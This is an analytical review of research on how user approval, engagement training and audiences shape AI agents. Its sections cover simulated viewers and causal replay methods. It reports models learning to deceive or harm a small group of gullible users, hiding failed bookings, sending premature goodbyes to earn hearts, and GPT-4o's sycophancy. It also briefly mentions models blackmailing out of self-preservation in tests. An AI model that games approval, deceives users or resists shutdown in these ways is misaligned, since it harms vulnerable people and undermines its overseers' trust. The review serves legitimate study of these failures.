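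Even such a small group can affect what a model learns. Suppose gameable users make up 2% of the audience and approve only of harmful answers, while everyone else approves only of responsible ones. A model that always answers responsibly gets approval from 98% of users, but one that gives harmful answers only to gameable users gets approval from everyone. Training for approval will therefore favor this targeting, as long as the model can find some clue to who is gameable. In this experiment, the users' background descriptions implied that gameable users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The targeting still occurred in a version that didn't describe them as gullible.

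This kind of targeting is hard to detect. After training with 2% gameable users, the model scored about the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, probably because the tests didn't contain the clues that triggered the behavior. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved models' scores on such tests but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when these examples made up 75% of the data.

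The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model learned a less obvious way to avoid a thumbs-down. Instead of claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, it discouraged users from booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather.

Williams and colleagues chose the 2% figure themselves, so it isn't an estimate of how many real people are vulnerable. They also tested targeting only in the therapy setting. The study is good evidence that retraining can lead a model to find and exploit a small group of people who reward harm, if such a group exists and the model can recognize it. Nobody seems to have published a test for this targeting with real users, and deliberately trying to produce it in an experiment would be hard to justify.

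### More hearts and more goodbyes

Meta has since retrained a model on the reactions of real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that people can attach to a message from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers trained a small model to predict which messages would get a heart, then used its predictions, along with rewards for helpfulness and safety, to train a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama.

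A live test compared three versions of the model, each on at least a million prompts. The versions differed only in how much weight training gave to predicted hearts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received, relative to baseline | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 9.7% more | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 28% more | 2.8% |

A 28% increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. Most of the visible change was in tone, which became warmer and more enthusiastic. The largest gains came in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat.

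People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received one. From this, the model learned to produce goodbyes before conversations had ended. In one example, the chatbot replied to a user's greeting that it had been nice chatting. Both heart-trained versions also produced about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

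Han and colleagues' average helpfulness score fell by 4% with the smaller weight and by 16% with the larger one, and safety scores fell too, although they write that they increased hearts while maintaining helpfulness and safety. They also found that the model predicting hearts was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. Training on its predictions would therefore do little to discourage pleasant but false answers, though the part of training that rewarded helpfulness may have limited the damage. The published tests don't measure deception or manipulation, so they don't show whether anything like Williams and colleagues' results occurred.

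Companies have continued to train models for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger that its developers optimized for social engagement over 15 rounds, with sustained gains. Their list of unsolved problems includes finding a principled way to detect reward hacking.

### How Moloch's Bargain tested competition

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied what happens when models compete for an audience. The title is their name for competitive success that comes at the expense of honesty or safety. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on three tasks:

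- In the sales task, the model read an Amazon product description and wrote a sales pitch.
- In the election task, it read a congressional candidate's biography and wrote a short campaign speech.
- In the social-media task, it read a news article and wrote a post aimed at getting likes.

The prompts told the models to stay faithful to what they had read. Each task used 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

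GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, each with a short biography. The two published examples are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. Each character read two versions of a text, wrote some thoughts about them and chose one version.

El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. The simpler method, rejection fine-tuning, keeps the version that most characters preferred and trains the model to produce it. The method minimizes

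$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \pi_\theta(m_y \mid a),$$

where $a$ is the product description, biography or article, and $m_y$ is the winning text with the reasoning that the model wrote before it. $\pi_\theta(m_y \mid a)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ produces that text, so a lower loss means that the winning text has become more likely.

The second method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what each character thought:

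$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TFB}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RFT}}(\theta) - \mathbb{E}\sum_{i=1}^{20} \log \pi_\theta(t_i \mid a, m_1, m_2).$$

Here $t_i$ is character $i$'s written reaction to the two versions, $m_1$ and $m_2$. Unlike a vote, which only shows the model which pitch won, the written reactions can show which parts people liked.

After training, GPT-4o checked the outputs for several kinds of harm. These are the results for text feedback:

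| Task and harm | Model | Wins against untrained version | Harm before | Harm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections: populism | Qwen | 53.0% | 26.69% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 54.9% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
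| | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.60% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 52.4% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

Harm increased in nine of the ten rows. Qwen's social-media disinformation increased the most, nearly tripling. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80. In a sales example, the model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone.

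### How large were the harms?

The paper's abstract makes the harms sound larger and more closely tied to the gains than the full results do. It correctly reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, but that amounts to about three more posts with disinformation in every hundred. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell by 28.9%.

The abstract also pairs results from different models and methods. The 6.3% increase in sales comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, but the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing paired with it comes from Llama with text feedback. In the elections, the gain in vote share comes from Llama, while the rises in disinformation and populism come from Qwen. "Sales" here means the chance that a pitch is chosen over another, so a 6.3% increase means being chosen 56.3% of the time instead of 50%.

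The evidence for the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is especially weak. GPT-4o checked each model's pitches three times, flagging 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54% of the untrained model's pitches and 2.73%, 2.54% and 2.54% of the trained model's. Two of the three checks found no difference, and most of the reported increase comes from one low reading for the untrained model. The evidence for the disinformation result for Qwen is much stronger, because every check of the trained model found far more disinformation than any check of the original.

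The definition of disinformation is narrow. GPT-4o looked for numbers or quantitative claims that weren't in the source. This would catch the altered death toll, but it would also flag a true statistic from outside the source and miss a false story with no numbers. Training may have made posts more specific in general, adding correct numbers as well as invented ones. In the bombing example, the untrained model gave no figures, and the version trained by rejection fine-tuning gave the right ones.

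The harms also seem too rare to explain most of the gains. Even if every additional Qwen post with an unsupported number, an extra 3.1% of posts, had gone from an even chance of winning to a certain win, the win rate would have risen by only about 1.6 percentage points. The actual increase was 7.5 points. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, perhaps livelier writing or subtler exaggeration that the check didn't catch. If livelier writing was responsible, developers could remove the flagged posts without losing much of their audience. But filtering might also lead the model to a less obvious form of manipulation, as it did in the booking experiment.

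### Would real people reward the same things?

El and Zou tested one of their results on people. They showed them pairs of product descriptions, one from the original Llama and one from the version trained with text feedback, and asked which would make someone more likely to buy the product. People chose the trained version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation.

This suggests that the gain in persuasiveness extended beyond simulated shoppers, at least for this task. The reported *p*-value of 0.00016 overstates the statistical evidence because the calculation treats all 925 choices as independent, even though they came from 38 sets of answers to 49 pairs of descriptions.

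The test provides almost no evidence about deception. At the trained model's misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, we would expect about one misleading description among the 49, so people must have preferred the trained version mostly for other reasons. Nobody checked whether they would still have chosen a false description after learning it was false, or whether they would have returned the product.

The type of audience also affected the harms. When El and Zou replaced the film characters with profiles listing age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city, most of the average gains in winning were larger. Populism and misrepresentation still increased, by averages of 19.3% and 18.0%, but disinformation in the elections didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. So competition for an audience doesn't necessarily increase every harm, even when it brings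 greater success. *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, an article about the study, calls the small number of simulated characters a significant limitation. The same problem applies to other work with simulated viewers.

Real audiences can also check claims and punish falsehoods, as El and Zou acknowledge. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who noticed that a chatbot was flattering them, stopped confiding in it, and used it only for practical tasks. Engagement measured over weeks might capture this change, but a thumbs-up on a single message wouldn't.

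It's unclear how stronger models would behave. Williams and colleagues found harmful behavior in models with up to 27 billion parameters, and Han and colleagues found reward hacking in a model with 70 billion, so the problem isn't limited to the smallest models. El and Zou also trained GPT-4o-mini for sales and social media, but they report only its win rates. OpenAI's system rejected their election training as unsafe. A more capable model might invent fewer details by accident but be better at deceiving people when deception is rewarded, and these experiments don't show which effect would be larger. No one appears to have independently replicated Moloch's Bargain on newer models or with real audiences providing the training signal.

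### What OpenAI said about GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users even when this was bad for them. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On the night of April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

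OpenAI published two explanations. The shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on "short-term feedback" and had not considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the ways OpenAI usually teaches its models, but doesn't directly attribute the failure to them.

According to OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and the use of newer data. Each change had looked helpful when tested alone. OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believed that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favor agreeable answers.

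OpenAI attributes part of the problem to thumbs data, but it doesn't claim that the ratings were the only cause or the largest one. It calls this an early assessment and doesn't report how much each change contributed. To isolate the effect of the new reward, OpenAI would have had to train a version with only the other changes and compare it with the full update. Meta's experiment with hearts was closer to such a test because its versions differed only in the weight on hearts. It showed that adding an approval reward can lower helpfulness even when the weight on helpfulness stays the same.

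User approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to launch the update. The company first tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' positive response. It was using approval to select a whole model instead of individual messages. OpenAI later called the decision wrong and said it would treat problems with a model's behavior as a reason to block a launch even when user tests look good.

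### Which mechanisms reach a streamed agent?

No published account seems to describe anyone regularly retraining a streamed agent on its viewers' responses. The AI Village uses other companies' models and replaces them as new ones come out. Retraining is more likely when operators train their own models, as Vedal and Ayrey have, but neither seems to have said whether viewers' reactions guided the choice of training data. Cobot, the LambdaMOO program, is a clearer example of an agent trained by its own audience.

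Selection almost certainly occurs, but it's hard to tell how much of it follows the audience's preferences. Ayrey could see how well Truth Terminal's earlier posts had done when he chose among its drafts, so the account could have drifted toward popular posts without any change in the model. Operators can also select more slowly, by keeping a popular format or replacing an unpopular model.

An agent can revise its work in context wherever it can see how people respond. Neuro-sama reads some of its chat, but the AI Village's merchandise contest was closer to the tweet experiment, because AI Digest told the agents to maximize profit and they could see their orders. But they had only a few dozen orders, which gave them little information about which designs worked. Claude probably can't revise this way in Claude Plays Pokémon, since it doesn't seem to see the chat.

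Streamed agents may also have learned to seek approval before they had viewers, because the companies that make their models train them partly on human preferences. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites research that found that preference data rewards social sycophancy. In the same research, 11 models protected a user's self-image far more than people did, and in 48% of cases they supported whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) disputes how much of this comes from preference training.

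*Locating Sycophancy* also describes an experiment in which models gave way more often when a person objected in a follow-up message than when they saw both positions at once. Casual feedback swayed them more than formal criticism. Viewers in a live chat mostly write casual follow-ups, so they may be able to influence an agent quite easily even though it has never been trained on their reactions. But they don't always succeed. The AI Village's agents kept looking for their imaginary contact list after several viewers had told them it didn't exist.

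## Can simulated viewers stand in for real ones?

Simulated viewers are useful for cheap trial runs, but nobody seems to have shown that they can predict how a real audience will treat an agent over days or weeks. Language models that play people tend to be more active, more polite and more alike than real users. This is a problem for much of the research on approval, because several experiments, including Moloch's Bargain, used language models as the audience.

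### How to build a viewer

A language-model viewer is a small agent whose prompt describes a person and what that person has just seen. Kim, Kim and colleagues built ten of them for *Does Persona Make LLMs K-pop Fans?* (2026), a pilot study in which simulated fans chat alongside a recorded four-minute performance by the South Korean girl group LOONA. Every eight seconds, the software takes each viewer through the same steps:

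1. It puts together a prompt from general instructions and the viewer's persona, such as a quiet fan who writes only when her favorite singer appears.
2. It adds the viewer's own last six messages, which serve as its memory, and the last ten entries in the shared chat, including any from the person watching.
3. It describes the current moment in words, such as the part of the song, who is singing and what the dancers are doing.
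4. The model decides whether to speak and, if so, writes a message of up to eight words.
5. The software waits between two and eight seconds, chosen at random, and posts the message.

These simulated viewers get only descriptions of the video, written by a person who watched it beforehand. No one can watch a live agent beforehand, so simulated viewers of a Pokémon stream would need screenshots or a running transcript, and they might misread the screen as badly as Claude did.

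### Rebuilding a real audience

*LiveSim* starts from real people rather than invented ones, using a major live-streaming platform's logs of 1,963 viewers and 7,243 sessions from September 2025 to March 2026. The platform had labeled most of these sessions as fraud, in which a streamer builds trust and then tries to move viewers to private channels.

Each viewer's profile draws on five kinds of information:

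- the viewer's nickname and signature;
- how often the viewer commented, gave likes or gifts, and went on to follow the streamer, send a private message or join a group;
- the kinds of stream the viewer visited;
- up to six telling moments from past sessions, each with the four actions before it;
- a language model's guesses about the viewer's needs, tone and reasons for watching.

The researchers then correct the profile. They hide an action from one of the viewer's past sessions and ask the model to predict it. If the prediction is wrong, the model writes a short rule about what it missed, such as that praise from other viewers raises this person's trust. The software tests the rules on the hidden actions and repeats the process for three rounds. It also pools lessons from some viewers to help with others.

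During a session, the simulated viewer has four internal states, namely interest, trust, desire and fatigue, each scored from 1 to 10. At every step, the model updates these states and chooses an action together:

$$(a_t,\, s_{t+1}) \sim \pi_v(\,\cdot \mid c_t,\, P,\, s_t,\, H_t)$$

$c_t$ is still the session context, $P$ is the corrected profile, $s_t$ is the four states, and $H_t$ is the viewer's memory of the session. The action $a_t$ is one of six, ranging from a like to a request to join a group. The states are part of the simulation, and the researchers warn against treating the profile as a record of what the real person thought.

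### How accurate are LiveSim's viewers?

The main accuracy test simulates one viewer at a time, in sessions that the researchers did not use to build the profiles. The streamer's words and everyone else's messages come from the real record. After each prediction, the software adds the viewer's real action to the history, so one mistake doesn't lead to another.

The streamer is therefore fixed, so it can't answer a simulated viewer's question or change its pitch when the viewer seems bored. The test measures how well the model predicts viewers' responses to a streamer, but it provides no evidence about how an agent would change in response to its viewers.

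The baselines were random choice, eight language models with uncorrected profiles, and simpler versions of the correction process. This table gives some of the results:

| Model playing the viewer | Exact action predicted | Gap in mix of actions | Conversion F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 15.2% | 0.339 | 34.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.0% | 0.131 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.4% | 0.155 | 50.7 |
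| Doubao-1.8 | 50.7% | 0.053 | 48.9 |
| Doubao-1.8 with one round of corrections | 51.4% | 0.040 | 51.8 |
| Doubao-1.8 with the full process | 51.9% | 0.030 | 55.3 |

The gap measures how much the simulated and real mixes of actions differ, and 0 means they are identical. "Conversion" means the viewer followed the streamer, sent a private message or joined a group during the session. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the model misses real conversions or predicts ones that didn't happen.

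GPT-4o-mini predicted the most actions correctly because it chose "comment" about 92% of the time. For that to work, comments must have made up at least about 45% of real viewers' actions. Always predicting a comment would therefore come fairly close to the full process in matching exact actions, though the researchers don't report that baseline. The corrections helped more with the mix of actions and with conversions. The real record also seems to leave out times when viewers stayed silent, so the test can't show whether simulated viewers write too much.

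In a harder test on a tenth of the data, the researchers left the simulated viewer's own actions in its history. Doubao-1.8's conversion F1 fell to 7.1 without corrections, compared with 48.8 with them. In the uncorrected runs, a typical simulated viewer asked a question, got no answer from the recorded streamer, and lost trust round after round.

### A streamer that answers

*LiveSim* also runs whole sessions in which language models play the streamer, the viewers and the streamer's secret accomplices in the chat. This time, the streamer responds to what the viewers write. As the researchers raised the density of accomplices from 0 to 0.4, the share of ordinary viewers who converted rose from 20.6% to 57.0%.

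In another experiment without accomplices, the software sent viewers warnings about fraud. Warnings written with knowledge of each viewer's internal states cut conversions from 18.2% to 8.6%, while a standard warning raised them to 18.5%. That small rise is probably noise, since the two experiments' starting rates, 20.6% and 18.2%, differ by more than two points in what seems to be the same setup. To tailor warnings this way, a real platform would have to guess viewers' internal states instead of reading them from the simulation.

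The researchers don't compare these conversion rates with those in the real sessions. They write that each simulated audience contains exactly the people who attended a real session, but their data cover only about two viewers per session on average, so either they chose sessions with unusually good coverage for this part or the simulated audiences were very small. The results are a reasonable source of ideas about how persuasion spreads through a chat, but they can't establish how large the effect would be among real viewers.

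### Did personas make better concert fans?

In the concert pilot, 11 Korean K-pop fans first watched the LOONA performance with no chat. They then watched it twice more with the ten simulated fans, who had personas in one viewing and not in the other, in random order. After each of these viewings, they rated how close they felt to the audience, how engaged they were, how they felt, and how natural the audience seemed.

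Personas greatly changed the chat itself. Without them, nearly every simulated fan wrote about 32 messages, the most the software allowed. In one session, all ten fans posted "orbits assemble" (Orbits are LOONA fans) at once, copying the phrase from an example in their instructions. With personas, the average ranged from 9 messages for the quietest fan to 32 for the most talkative. But a newcomer instructed to "type rarely" still wrote about 31. Giving a fan a reason to stay quiet, such as waiting for one singer, worked much better than just telling it to be quiet.

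The participants rated the audience with personas as more natural (5.45 out of 7, compared with 4.00), but no other rating differed clearly. Even the evidence for naturalness is weak, because its *p*-value was 0.045 and Kim and colleagues tested ten scores. They also used a statistical test meant for separate groups, although the same people rated both audiences. With 11 participants, the pilot could easily have missed a real effect on closeness or engagement.

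Eight participants said they hadn't clearly noticed individual personalities. One had mainly followed the overall mood of the chat. Several also felt left out because they weren't LOONA fans and didn't know the group. The pilot didn't compare the simulated audience with a real crowd, and the recorded singers couldn't respond to anyone. It therefore mainly tested whether people enjoy a simulated audience, rather than whether such an audience behaves like a real one.

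### Message volume and bursts

A simulated audience should write about as much as a real one, and at similar times. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 simulations of a month on a technology forum with 30 real months from Voat, a site similar to Reddit. The numbers of users and new posts were about right, partly because the researchers had set the simulation's activity rates using Voat data, but the simulated users wrote too many comments.

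*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency on Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform with live streams. Real users engaged, for example by liking or following, in fewer than 10% of the recorded cases. Models such as Gemini 3 Flash overestimated engagement by 40 to 60%. An agent tested on viewers simulated by these models would seem more popular than it is.

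Timing is harder to reproduce. Researchers often measure it with a burstiness score,

$$B = \frac{\sigma - \mu}{\sigma + \mu},$$

where $\mu$ is the average gap between messages and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gaps. Perfectly regular messages score −1, messages at random times score about 0, and flurries separated by long silences score closer to 1. In *ProAgentBench* (2026), Tang, Tang and colleagues recorded when people at work on their computers turned to an AI assistant, and the score was 0.787. When a language model decided at the same moments whether to do so, it was only 0.166. *Toward Temporal Realism in City-Scale Crisis Response Simulation using LLM Agents* (2026) cites similar bursts in email, phone calls and short messages, so viewers in a chat probably behave this way too.

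A high score doesn't prove that an audience is realistic. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), AI agents on Moltbook also posted in bursts, probably because their software sent requests in batches. Bursts in a stream's chat should come when something happens on screen or when viewers respond to each other. The concert pilot used a random delay to prevent simultaneous bursts, yet participants described synchronized, spam-like reactions as part of what made a crowd seem real. A better check would fit the same Hawkes process to a real chat and a simulated one, and compare how many further messages each message triggers. Nobody seems to have done this for a streamed agent.

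### Diversity

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulated users with real people who had asked a chatbot for help. The researchers sorted 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing into types of behavior, such as how people made requests or gave feedback, and did the same for simulated conversations. On a scale where 0 means identical, two groups of real users differed by 0.028 for coding, while the best simulated user differed from real users by 0.246. For writing, the figures were 0.020 and 0.411, and the model that scored 0.411 had trained on data that overlapped with the test.

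The Kuaishou data show the sameness more directly. Chen and colleagues divided how much one user's behavior varies by how much users differ from each other. The ratio was about 0.29 for real users and between 0.7 and 0.87 for simulated ones, so a single simulated user's behavior varied almost as much as behavior differed between simulated users. A crowd of such users would tend to agree on advice, much like viewers who copy each other.

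Larger models don't reliably simulate users better. Performance improved steadily with size in only two of the model families that Mehri and colleagues tested. A mix of simulators that behave differently resembled real users more closely, so several models together can probably simulate an audience better than the best model alone.

### Persistence across days

Real viewers come back. In the AI Village, a viewer called paleink helped Claude Opus 4 with its store name and then helped Gemini more than two weeks later. A simulated viewer in a study of such a run would have to remember the agents, change its opinion of them and sometimes lose interest.

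Past behavior matters for predicting what people do. Chen and colleagues traced 180 purchases and similar decisions on Kuaishou and found that more than 60% depended on something the user had seen more than three days before. When they removed a user's history or replaced it with someone else's, models' predictions got much worse. But giving the models more history didn't consistently help, even when it fit in their context.

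The simulated forum users had no memory of their own, and the same pairs of users talked to each other less often than on Voat. *LiveSim* builds profiles from several sessions but simulates each session independently, so it doesn't test whether a viewer who feels cheated in one session skips the next. There seems to be no evidence that simulated viewers can stay realistic for weeks.

### Trolling

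Most language models are trained to be polite, so they imitate trolls poorly. Tomašević and colleagues used a model without the usual safety training, and it produced plenty of hostility. But the simulated posts that started a discussion were more toxic than real ones, while the simulated comments were less toxic.

*Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) reports more encouraging results. Simulated users with less agreeable personalities wrote more toxic messages, as in real data, and toxic messages tended to get toxic replies. However, the correlation between agreeableness and toxicity was stronger in the simulation (−0.32) than in real data (−0.18).

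Trolling can also be polite. The AI Village's squirrel campaign made absurd claims about the market in polite language, so a toxicity score would probably miss it. To run such a campaign, viewers must notice that an agent is gullible, agree on a joke and keep it going. No published test seems to check whether simulated viewers can do this. The Kuaishou data can't help much either, since the researchers removed interactions that a model had flagged as harmful.

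### Spending

There is even less evidence on spending. The Kuaishou benchmark includes gifts and purchases during live streams, but combines them with likes, comments and other actions in one score. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, got an F1 of 31.7 out of 100. Three people given the same information averaged 46.8 on a sample of the tasks, so people also find them hard. *LiveSim* lets viewers give gifts but doesn't measure how well it predicts those gifts, and none of its three kinds of conversion involves a payment.

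Simulated viewers also don't give up real money when they donate. A model can choose "gift" without having less to spend on other things, unless the software gives it a budget and somebody checks that it spends as real viewers do. This makes simulated donations a poor guide to how much an agent like those in the AI Village would raise.

### An agent that behaves in a new way

For studying feedback, the most important test is whether simulated viewers respond as real ones would when the agent does something they haven't seen before. A simulator can fit past sessions well and still get viewers' reactions wrong when the agent starts insulting people or refuses a popular request.

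The closest evidence comes from customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people and 31 language-model simulators bring the same 165 problems to the same AI agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulated customers gave more information at once and rarely got angry. Of the messages people wrote, 29% were short and 15% were polite, compared with 1% and 49% of GPT-4o's.

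The researchers tried to fix this by telling one model how real customers behave. Some features became more human, but the overall score for similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

This comparison shows that replacing people with simulators can change how well an agent appears to perform. It doesn't test whether simulators can predict the effect of a change in the agent. To test that, researchers would need to record how simulated viewers respond to a new version of an agent, then show it to real viewers and compare the responses. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't capture two-way interaction between an agent and its viewers, and *LiveSim* hasn't tested that interaction against real viewers.

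### Scripts, statistics, models and paid viewers

Researchers can also use simpler substitutes. Scripted messages work well for testing things like whether an agent will obey a stranger. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) tests a digital avatar for live streams on questions built from real interactions with viewers, and measures the avatar's speed with a fixed replay. A statistical generator, such as a Hawkes process, can produce realistic message times, but the text of the messages has to come from another source.

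| Audience | Cost | Repeatability | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted messages | Very low | Exact | Real wording is possible, but nobody reacts to the agent |
| Statistical generator | Low once fitted to data | Exact with the same random numbers and the same agent behavior | Good timing is possible, with little understanding of events |
| Language-model viewers | Moderate, and rises with every decision | Partial | They react to events, but are too active, polite and similar |
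| Paid human viewers | High | Low | Their reactions are human, but they are there for the pay |

To estimate the work involved, suppose 100 viewers watch for two hours, the length of an early AI Village day, and each decide every eight seconds whether to write. Language models would have to make 90,000 decisions. Paid people would have to work 200 hours for that one day and more than 4,000 hours for a month of weekdays.

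Language-model viewers are less repeatable than they seem. Saving the random numbers helps only until the agent does something different, because every later prompt then changes too. Companies also retire models, which can make an exact rerun impossible. Running the whole simulation many times, as Tomašević and colleagues did, at least shows how much the results vary by chance.

Paid viewers aren't a perfect standard either. The customers in the study by Zhou and colleagues were crowd workers playing a part, and a paid viewer may sit through a boring stream that a real one would leave. But three separate groups of these workers behaved much more like each other than like any simulator. Their average similarity score was 92.7 out of 100, compared with 76.0 for the best model.

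Zhou and colleagues recommend testing agents broadly with simulators, then repeating a smaller, varied set of tasks with people to see whether the agents rank in the same order. Researchers could do the same with versions of a streamed agent. But the tests with people would have to last long enough for the agent and its audience to change each other, so even a small check could take weeks.

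## How can the audience's effect be isolated, and what is lost when the audience is removed?

A researcher can measure the effect of one viewer's message by restoring the agent to the moment before the message arrived, running it forward many times with and without the message, and comparing what the agent does next. Separating the effect of the messages from the effect of the feedback loop requires an experiment with three kinds of audience and far more runs than any streamed agent has had. Even that experiment would miss much of what happens in public, because reputations, donations and pressure on the operator build up over weeks.

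### Restoring the moment before a message

Take the hint in the AI Village that Claude Opus 4's store name was too long. Opus opened its store after receiving it, but might have tried a shorter name anyway. A researcher could check in four steps:

1. Rebuild everything the model had in its input just before the hint, including its instructions, memory, recent chat and latest screenshot.
2. Make two copies of this state, and add the hint to one of them.
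3. Let the model continue from each copy many times, since its choices vary by chance.
4. Count how often it shortens the name in each set.

The effect of message $m$ on the chance of action $A$ in state $s$ is then

$$\Delta = P(A \mid s, m) - P(A \mid s).$$

As a made-up example, if Opus shortened the name in 18 of 20 continuations with the hint and 2 of 20 without it, the hint would have raised the chance of shortening it by about 80 percentage points.

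*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) provides software for testing the effect of an agent's own decisions. It restores the agent's state at one step, changes that step and runs the agent forward repeatedly. The method in *Bridge Evidence* (2026) is closer to deleting a viewer's message. It removes one of the ten documents shown to an agent after a search and continues the run from there, with the earlier history unchanged. It repeats this for every document in every search. Researchers could test each message in a chat log the same way.

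*Bridge Evidence* attributes any change in what the agent does next to the missing document alone. That claim is too strong when there is only one continuation, because the agent might have acted differently by chance. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) argues that a single sample is inadequate for judging what caused a model's behavior. It also found that a model's stated reasons can mislead. In test scenarios where models resorted to blackmail, sentences about self-preservation in their reasoning had little effect on whether they did it. So even if an agent writes that it is making a game because a visitor asked, researchers still have to remove the request to see whether it mattered.

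Deleting messages one at a time can miss their effect, because if two viewers give the same useful hint, removing either one changes nothing. Shah's software can instead use the Shapley value, which averages a step's contribution over all the combinations of other steps that could be present. Two hints that would each have been enough then split the credit equally. This takes a lot of computation with hundreds of messages, so it would be more practical to group messages that say the same thing and delete the whole group.

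It also helps to run a version in which a neutral greeting replaces the hint. Any message at all may get an agent out of a loop, and if the hint were compared only with silence, that effect would be mistaken for an effect of the advice.

### Why the original run is a bad comparison

Measuring a message's effect requires rerunning the moment both with and without the message. Rerunning only the version without it and comparing the results with the original run is cheaper but can mislead. Suppose an agent abandons its goal in 30% of continuations whatever viewers write, and happened to do so in the original run. The reruns without the message would show a 30% abandonment rate, compared with 100% in the one original run, so the message would appear to have caused most of the difference. Reruns with the message would also give 30%, which shows that the message had no effect.

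Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, proves a version of this for an artificial four-step agent. When the agent decides every later step again and the result is compared with the original run, a step with no influence on the outcome gets exactly the same score as the decisive step.

Mahale instead proposes reusing the original run's random numbers, so that only the step under study differs. A step with no influence then always scores exactly zero, but a zero doesn't prove that a step had no influence. In Mahale's example, the decisive step also scores zero in about one run in ten, because its direct effect and its effect through a later step cancel out.

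Few outside researchers could reuse the random numbers anyway. Shah notes that models hosted by companies give varying answers even at the setting meant to remove randomness, partly because the servers process many users' requests together. A model on the researcher's own machine repeated its output exactly when it handled one request at a time with a fixed seed. Ayrey might be able to do this with Truth Terminal, since he trained the model himself. For Claude or Gemini, it is more practical to run both versions many times.

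### What the records can't restore

The AI Village's public dataset leaves out the exact prompts, replaces passwords, and removes images embedded in messages. AI Digest also hasn't released the harness code. A researcher would have to rebuild each prompt approximately, using the changelog to work out which version of the harness was running. They could check the rebuilt prompts by replaying ordinary moments unchanged and measuring how often the model repeats its logged action, which Shah calls the action-match rate.

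The original model may also no longer be available, and rerunning a 2025 conversation on a 2026 model tests how the newer model would have responded to the viewer.

The outside world is even harder to restore. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) lists hidden state, irreversible operations and changing external services as limits on this kind of replay. Nobody can unsend an email or restore a shop's website to how it was in June 2025. Shah excludes real tools with side effects and uses imitations instead.

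Much of this matters less if the researcher looks only at the agent's next action, before it reaches the outside world. There is good evidence that such short replays can be informative. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues cut off real ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and had a newer OpenAI model write the next reply. They used these replies to predict how often the new model would misbehave after release. Across 60 predictions, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

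The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay environment and the real one, such as tools that behaved differently. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. An agent that uses live websites depends on its environment far more than a chatbot does, so its replays would probably be less accurate.

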